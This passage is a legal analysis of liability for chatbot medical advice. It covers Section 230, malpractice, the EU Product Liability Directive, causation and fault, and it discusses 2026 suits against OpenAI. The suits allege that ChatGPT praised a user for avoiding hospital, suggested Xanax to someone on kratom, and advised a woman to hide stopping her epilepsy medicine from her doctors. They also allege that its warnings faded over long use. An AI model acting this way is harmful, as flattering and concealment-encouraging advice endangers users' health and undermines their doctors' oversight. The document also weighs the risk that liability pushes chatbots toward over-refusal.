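A chatbot company provides an online service, but it also has to show that the harmful information came from another "information content provider". The statute defines that term to include anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. In version B, the user contributed the belief that the tablets cause dizziness and the decision to stop, and the model added the supplements, the description of their effects and the implication that they are an adequate replacement. On an ordinary reading, the company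 is therefore at least partly responsible for the information.

The company's best reply starts from a 2008 appeals court ruling about Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site, which held that a site loses immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. A chatbot company could argue that the user supplied the dangerous part and that its model only processed the request, as a neutral tool would. That might work if the user asked the chatbot to correct the spelling of a message about stopping the tablets. It is much less convincing when the model recommends a substitute, because the user had none in mind and asked the model for one.

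The company could also point out that other people wrote its training text, but the model composes a new answer, and often nobody else has written the sentence that caused the harm. Immunity is more plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page accurately. A summary is harder to classify, especially if it leaves out a warning on the page about stopping treatment.

Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-generated content might fall outside Section 230. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, have also said that it does not protect such content, but these remarks do not bind courts. Claimants can also try to avoid the immunity by suing over design. In California's social media litigation, *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024) explains that Section 230 protects the publication of third-party content but did not bar some theories of negligence.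 *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that the judge later sent three of those cases to trial.

### Professional advice

A doctor who agrees to examine, advise or treat someone owes that person the care of a reasonably competent doctor. To win a malpractice case, the patient must prove that a doctor-patient relationship existed, that the doctor failed to meet that standard and that the failure caused an injury, usually with testimony from another doctor. A doctor who writes a newspaper column normally has no such relationship with readers.

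Whether the law treats an answer as professional advice matters when the question rests on a false premise, because a competent clinician has to question what a patient says. If a patient told their doctor they were stopping their tablets and the doctor only named some supplements, the patient's mistake would not excuse the doctor's failure to ask about that decision.

Lawyers have generally assumed that a chatbot doesn't owe its users the duty of care that a clinician owes a patient. Software can't hold a licence or agree to take on a patient, and often no human at the company knows about the conversation. Companies also deny in their terms that they provide medical care. This denial is probably the weakest of these reasons, because a court can infer a professional relationship from what the parties do. The lack of human involvement is a stronger reason, but a company that assigned clinicians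 to review conversations could no longer rely on it.

A person without a licence may still be held to professional standards. In *Brown v. Shyne*, a 1926 New York case, a woman said that an unlicensed chiropractor's treatment had paralysed her. The court said he should be judged by professional standards because he claimed to be qualified, but it did not accept the missing licence as proof of negligence. New York later changed the rule on missing licences by statute. Elsewhere, a claimant may still have to show that the advice itself was careless.

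Private claimants therefore often present unlicensed practice as deception. Garcia's complaint described characters labelled "Psychologist" and "Therapist", and Conway accepted these as examples of deceptive conduct. But she noted that the complaint never specifically alleged that Sewell believed the characters had licences. The claim survived because he allegedly believed they were real people.

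California's unfair competition law, which the Raine family uses, allows claims based on violations of other laws, which can include licensing statutes. Its remedies are mainly court orders and the return of money, so a stroke patient would need another claim to recover medical costs. A claim based on a licensing statute also fits a chatbot that is presented as a therapist better than one that gives bad advice with a disclaimer that it is not a doctor.

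### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European Union legislation has settled part of the product question. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people install it or use it online. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, while a 1985 directive continues to cover earlier ones. A software update that substantially modifies a product can make it count as a new one, so a chatbot released before that date could later come under the new rules.

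A claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them. Damage includes physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and the effect of a product's ability to keep learning.

Several provisions make proof easier. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. If the company does not comply, the court presumes the product is defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

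Another presumption may be more useful against a chatbot company. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant can show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court will presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the person had stopped taking the tablets before asking the chatbot.

The directive keeps some distinction between software and information. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that inaccurate health advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. A column in the newspaper had told readers to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The new directive's introductory text similarly states that information is not a product, and gives the content of e-books as an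 example.

A chatbot company could rely on this to argue that its software is a product but its answers are not. A claimant could respond, with good reason, that a chatbot is made to generate answers, whereas printing a newspaper does not generate the advice in it. If dangerous answers result from the way the company trained the software, they are evidence that the software is defective. The Court of Justice has not yet decided that question under the new directive.

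Member states must also pass national laws to implement the directive by December 9, 2026. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. But an injured person generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company. People may therefore be able to use the new presumptions in one country before another, even for the same chatbot.

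## Who is responsible when the user supplied the wrong premise?

However a court classifies a chatbot's answer, an injured person has to prove that the answer caused the injury. If that person gave the chatbot a wrong or incomplete account, the company can argue that the mistake was the person's own. Four suits that users or their families brought against OpenAI in 2026 raise this problem, but no trial has tested the allegations.

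### Four suits over health advice

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in July. His account appears in the *Winters Complaint* (2026) by Tech Justice Law, the advocacy group that represents him. He had told ChatGPT about a gut disorder and chronic prostatitis, and had uploaded laboratory results and X-rays. On June 4, 2025, he had a dizzy spell, typed in his blood pressure and asked what had caused it. Four days later, a worse spell forced him to stop mid-sermon. Paramedics examined him and told him his condition appeared stable.

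Over the next five weeks, ChatGPT allegedly diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and assured him that resting in a recliner was right. On June 10 he was too dizzy to walk. He lay on the floor and photographed the distance to his chair, and ChatGPT explained how to scoot back but did not tell him to get help. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was "crazy for not going to the hospital", it called his choice "incredibly brave". In July he mentioned tenderness in his groin, and it replied that this was very likely not dangerous. On July 13 he called 911, and doctors found massive blood clots in both lungs.

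Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died of an overdose on May 31, 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT advised him that day to take Xanax for nausea from kratom, according to ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death*. Nelson had told the chatbot about the kratom and the nausea. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* adds that ChatGPT allegedly suggested Xanax unprompted and acknowledged that he was high, but never told him the combination would probably kill him. Pain News Network's *Lawsuit Claims ChatGPT’s ‘Unlicensed Practice of Medicine’ Led to Teen’s Death* reports that he had also drunk alcohol, and that his parents want damages and a pause in the rollout of ChatGPT Health. They sued in May 2026, and Florida cites his death in its own suit against OpenAI.

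David Rosenthal went into hospital with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting ChatGPT. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports his allegations that the chatbot helped him choose medicines, instructed him on doses and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor. He argues that this violated California law.

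Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026, and her parents sued OpenAI in October. Their claims include product liability. They allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for her to come off her anti-seizure medicine, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died* reports that they also allege ChatGPT encouraged her to do this without medical supervision and advised her to hide it from her doctors.

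OpenAI responded to Winters that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. Its spokesperson told Reuters that treating chatbots as the whole explanation for people's medical decisions "oversimplifies a much bigger challenge". The company called Nelson's death heartbreaking. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that the company also said he had used a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. *AI in Health Care* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that the court has added Winters's case to the group of undecided ChatGPT suits in San Francisco.

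### Who introduced the mistake?

In version B of the blood pressure example, the user plainly supplies the false premise. The real cases are less clear. Winters told ChatGPT about his symptoms and his fear of Parkinson's disease, and he alleges that the diagnosis of dysautonomia came from ChatGPT. But his own complaint quotes a note in which a hospital doctor called it "self-diagnosed from the internet", which OpenAI could use to argue that the idea was his.

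The chat logs should show who first introduced the diagnosis, and few malpractice cases have such a complete record. Once the diagnosis was in the conversation, later answers could build on it regardless of who had introduced it. ChatGPT's memory feature also saved notes about Winters's health for use in other conversations, so a premise the chatbot invented could reappear weeks later as if the user had supplied it.

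| Case | What the user brought | What ChatGPT allegedly added | A cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winters | Dizziness, blood pressure readings, old diagnoses, later a tender groin | A diagnosis and a plan to rest at home | Get examined; ask about breathlessness and leg pain |
| Nelson | Nausea after taking kratom | The suggestion of Xanax | Warn against the mixture and explain when to call an ambulance |
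| Rosenthal | A decision to ignore his doctor | Help with medicines, and reassurance | Ask what the doctor advised and why he disagrees |
| Wan | Epilepsy and a medicine that controlled it | A schedule for stopping, and advice to hide it | Warn that stopping can cause seizures and that her doctor must plan any change |

To be liable, OpenAI needed to foresee only this general kind of harm, not these exact conversations, and there is strong evidence that it did. In its August 2024 safety document for GPT-4o, OpenAI called for more research on "emotional overreliance" and on medical uses. In April 2025, weeks before Winters's first dizzy spell, it withdrew the overly agreeable update. Dupré's *Not a Doctor* also quotes OpenAI's January 2026 statement that health is "already one of the most common ways people use ChatGPT".

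OpenAI can reply that it may expect some users to be mistaken without being able to recognise each mistake. Dizziness usually has a harmless cause, and trained paramedics didn't identify a clot either. This reply is much weaker in Wan's case. Her medicine's leaflet would have carried a warning against stopping suddenly or without a doctor, so recognising the danger in her request didn't require any information the chatbot lacked.

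### Would a better answer have changed the outcome?

California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm, which normally requires that the harm would not have happened without that conduct. In a chatbot case, a flaw in the product must have led to the bad answer, the answer must have changed what the person did, and that action must have caused the injury.

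ChatGPT's advice may have harmed Winters in one of two ways. His doctors attributed the clots to lack of movement, which would mean that the advice to rest helped cause them. But they also thought his earlier symptoms might have come from a series of smaller clots. If so, he may have had clots before ChatGPT recommended the recliner, and the advice harmed him by delaying his care. Winters supports this second explanation in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, where he describes six weeks of symptoms that ChatGPT had attributed to something else.

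Both could be true, since weeks in a chair could make an existing problem much worse, but they need different evidence. To prove that delay harmed him, Winters must show that doctors would probably have found the clots in June. The paramedics' assessment helps OpenAI here, although they didn't have a hospital's scanners.

It is harder to prove what a person would have done after a better answer. Winters had spent years seeing doctors who largely dismissed his symptoms. People at his church urged him to go to hospital and his wife is a nurse, yet he stayed at home. OpenAI could argue that one more warning would have changed nothing. But he followed ChatGPT's instructions closely, including the breathing exercises. He also repeatedly asked whether it was certain he didn't need professional help, so he would quite possibly have accepted a no.

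Wan's parents need medical evidence that stopping the medicine caused her death. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested this claim. The allegation about hiding the change also matters to causation, because her doctors could not object to a change they didn't know about.

Each extra link gives the defence something else to dispute. If the three links were independent and each was 70% likely, the whole chain would be only 34% likely (0.7³), well short of the more than 50% likelihood that a civil claimant must prove. Juries don't usually multiply probabilities, but a defence lawyer can get a similar effect by raising some doubt about each link.

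### The user's share of the fault

A user's own actions break the causal chain only if they are so unusual that the company could not reasonably have expected them. Following medical advice is not unusual. The user's initial mistake does not help the company much either, since courts have long expected carmakers to design for crashes even though drivers usually cause them.

The company would have a strong defence if the person in version B had lied to the chatbot by saying that their doctor had told them to stop the tablets, because a good answer to that message would have helped them stop. Someone who is honestly wrong about what is causing their dizziness deserves more sympathy, because patients aren't expected to be able to diagnose themselves.

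More often, the user's fault reduces the damages. In California, a jury divides responsibility by percentage in strict product liability cases as well as negligence cases. A claimant with losses of $1 million who was 30% at fault would receive $700,000. Florida, where Winters lives, instead bars most negligence claims by people who were more than half at fault. North Carolina, where he last led a church, still bars most such claims if the claimant was at fault at all. Winters is relying on California law, and OpenAI would have a reason to dispute that choice.

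Evidence that Nelson trusted ChatGPT helps both sides. Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026) reports that when his mother once questioned whether ChatGPT was always reliable, he told her that it had access to everything on the internet and so "had to be right". His parents can use this to argue that he would have heeded a warning from ChatGPT, while OpenAI can argue that he had been told to be careful and took no notice. The alcohol could also matter. If Nelson never mentioned it, his account was incomplete, although he had allegedly told ChatGPT enough to make Xanax a dangerous suggestion even without the alcohol.

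### Terms of use and fading warnings

OpenAI displayed a short notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Winters calls the notice "small" and "meager". According to Tech Justice Law, on October 29, 2025, the company also prohibited people from using its products for personalised medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement.

That rule came too late to affect Winters or Nelson. It could matter in Wan's case, depending on when she asked about her medicine. But ten weeks after adopting the rule, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and invited people to connect their medical records, so jurors might doubt that the company expected users not to ask for personal advice.

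Contract terms also offer little protection against claims for physical injury. In California, a company generally can't use them to avoid strict liability for a defective product. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the state's Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had required a patient to sign. Terms and notices are more useful to OpenAI as evidence of how much trust a sensible user would have placed in the answers.

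Winters argues that ChatGPT's warnings faded as he relied on it more. In October 2024, when he asked about numbness in his thigh, it told him to consult a healthcare provider. By February 2025, it was interpreting a prostate test without that advice and offering him a treatment plan. His complaint includes a graph plotting the warnings against his use of ChatGPT.

ChatGPT still gave some warnings. In June 2025, it mentioned discussing his symptoms with a neurologist and taking medicines "with a skilled provider". OpenAI will presumably point to these passages. But ChatGPT also told him that he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend". A general suggestion to see a doctor does little good if the chatbot also specifically assures the user that the visit is unnecessary.

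If warnings do fade, OpenAI probably can't claim to be surprised, because ArentFox Schiff reports that the company has acknowledged its safeguards can "degrade" during long conversations. ArentFox Schiff advises healthcare organisations to use warnings that do not fade and that people cannot dismiss. This is technically simple, since ordinary software can display a fixed message whatever the model writes. The effect on users is less certain, because people stop noticing messages they see every day, and Winters kept asking for advice after reading the early disclaimers.

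### What counts as reasonable care?

To win a negligence case, a claimant must show that the company took less care than it should have. Winters's lawyers want courts to hold chatbots to the standard of a licensed physician, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. Their complaint mostly uses a more cautious standard, that of a "reasonably prudent technology company", which would have tested more thoroughly, warned more clearly and set hard stops for medical conversations.

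Neither phrase tells a jury what ChatGPT should have written. Several existing standards could help fill the gap.

| Possible standard | What it would require in version B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| DISCERN and similar instruments | Sources, balance, risks and alternatives | An answer that accepts the false premise can score 77 out of 80 |
| The company's own benchmarks and rules | Whatever the company chose to test or promise | A company with lax rules would face a lower standard |
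| The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper | Tests of information gathering and of settling on an explanation too early | It isn't policy, and it came after these injuries |
| A competent clinician | Tell the person not to stop yet, ask about the dizziness, arrange a review | A chatbot cannot examine anyone, and many questions need no clinician |

Quality instruments such as DISCERN are the poorest fit for this question, although OpenAI could still present high scores as evidence of care. A company's own rules are better evidence, but courts should be wary of making them the whole standard, since that would punish companies for writing strict rules.

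For high-risk questions, the most useful comparison is a competent clinician who can't see the patient, such as a nurse on a telephone advice line. The nurse also has to rely on what the caller reports, and has a duty to ask about what the caller leaves out. A reasonable company could test whether its chatbot does what the nurse would do when someone wants to stop an essential medicine or can no longer stand up, though it would not have to match the nurse on every question about sore throats.

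Winters also tries to avoid this debate with a claim of negligence per se. Under California's evidence code, a court presumes carelessness if the defendant broke a law meant to prevent that kind of harm to that kind of person, and the violation caused the injury. He relies on the state's ban on unlicensed medical practice and its newer law against AI systems that imply a licensed human is giving the advice. The newer law took effect on January 1, 2026, almost six months after his embolism, so it is hard to see how OpenAI could have broken it when advising him. The older law was already in force, but, like Pennsylvania's case, it raises the unsettled question of whether a company can practise medicine through its software.

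### Premise sensitivity as evidence

Premise sensitivity, the drop in safe answers when a message contains a false premise, could help a claimant show that a danger was foreseeable and measurable. It could also help the company if the chatbot answered almost as safely with the premise as without it, because the bad answer the claimant received might then have been a rare error rather than a sign of a defective design.

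A high figure is also ambiguous. It shows that the user's message changed the answer, so OpenAI could cite it as proof that the user caused the problem. The claimant instead needs to compare the chatbot with a safer design that receives the same message.

Chatbot Y, from the earlier invented example, gave unsafe answers to 42% of messages with the false premise. If a feasible safer version gave unsafe answers to only 10% of them, and failed only where Y also failed, it would have prevented 32 of every 42 unsafe answers, or 76%. A claimant who received one of Y's unsafe answers could then argue that the safer design would probably have prevented it. If the safer version still failed on 30% of the messages, it would have prevented only 29% of Y's unsafe answers, and the claimant would need other evidence.

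Later models are an obvious comparison for claimants to use. In May 2026, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.5 Instant had reduced factual problems in health answers by 71%. In California, claimants generally can't use later improvements to prove negligence, but they can use them in strict product liability claims. They would also need to show that the newer model accepts fewer wrong premises from users, not just that it makes fewer factual errors.

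For Winters, a more direct test would be to replay his conversations. Experts could give GPT-4o the message about his groin many times in each of three ways: with his full history, with the history but no mention of dysautonomia, and on its own. If it recommended an examination only when the history was missing, that would support his claim that long use made the product more dangerous. OpenAI would have to provide the retired model with the same settings and saved memories.

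Companies may avoid tests whose results could end up in court. ArentFox Schiff warns developers that claimants will probably demand records of safety testing. Courts can counter the incentive not to test by treating a failure to test for obvious dangers as carelessness in itself.

### What liability could cost other patients

If people could sue OpenAI over harmful advice, it would pay for its worst answers but would not collect most of the value of its best ones, such as those that send someone to hospital in time. It might therefore make its chatbot refuse more than is good for patients. Competition limits this because people can leave a chatbot that refuses too much, but a few very large verdicts could cost more than the lost subscriptions.

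Many of these users also have poor alternatives. Winters turned to the internet because doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms. Pain News Network attributes Nelson's death partly to patients being unable to speak candidly with doctors. Someone who hides drug use from a doctor may admit it to a chatbot, and a good answer could save their life.

Adults also have the right to refuse treatment, stop a medicine or stay away from hospital. A doctor must explain what could happen and then respect the decision. Wan may have had good reasons to dislike her medicine. An answer that respected her choice could have helped her raise those reasons with her neurologist and ask about other drugs. Advice to conceal the change would not have supported her autonomy.

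### Would the requested court orders help?

Winters wants OpenAI to end conversations automatically when someone needs immediate medical help. He points out that ChatGPT already blocks requests for copyrighted song lyrics. But lyrics are much easier to recognise than emergencies, and false alarms would be common. Suppose one health conversation in 1,000 is an emergency, and a detector catches 90% of emergencies but wrongly flags 2% of other conversations. In a million conversations, it would end 900 correctly and about 20,000 by mistake.

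Ending the conversation could also be harmful when the detector is right. On June 10, Winters was lying on the floor with his phone. He needed to be told to call an ambulance, and perhaps how to stay safe until it came. Showing a prominent emergency message and then discussing only how to get help would be safer than ending the conversation, and false alarms would do less harm.

He also asks that the chatbot refuse all questions about diagnosis and treatment, in a way users can't get around. That rule would probably have prevented Wan's schedule and Nelson's Xanax suggestion. Applied strictly, it would also block good answers like the one Santoso received, and it might have missed Winters's request for help getting back to his chair. A narrower order could forbid the chatbot from planning how to stop a prescribed medicine without the prescriber, but require it to explain the danger and suggest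 whom to call.

The plaintiff's request to pause ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe has a clearer purpose but a weaker link to his injury, because OpenAI launched the product six months after his embolism. His complaint describes it as built on GPT-4o's foundations, although the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ran on a GPT-5 mini model. An audit would still be useful if it tested how the product handles false premises and long arguments, and a court could order one without first pausing the product.

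Winters also wants OpenAI to destroy GPT-4o or stop offering it. The company has already retired the model, so destroying it would protect few current users. It would also remove the only system on which he and the other claimants could replay their conversations.
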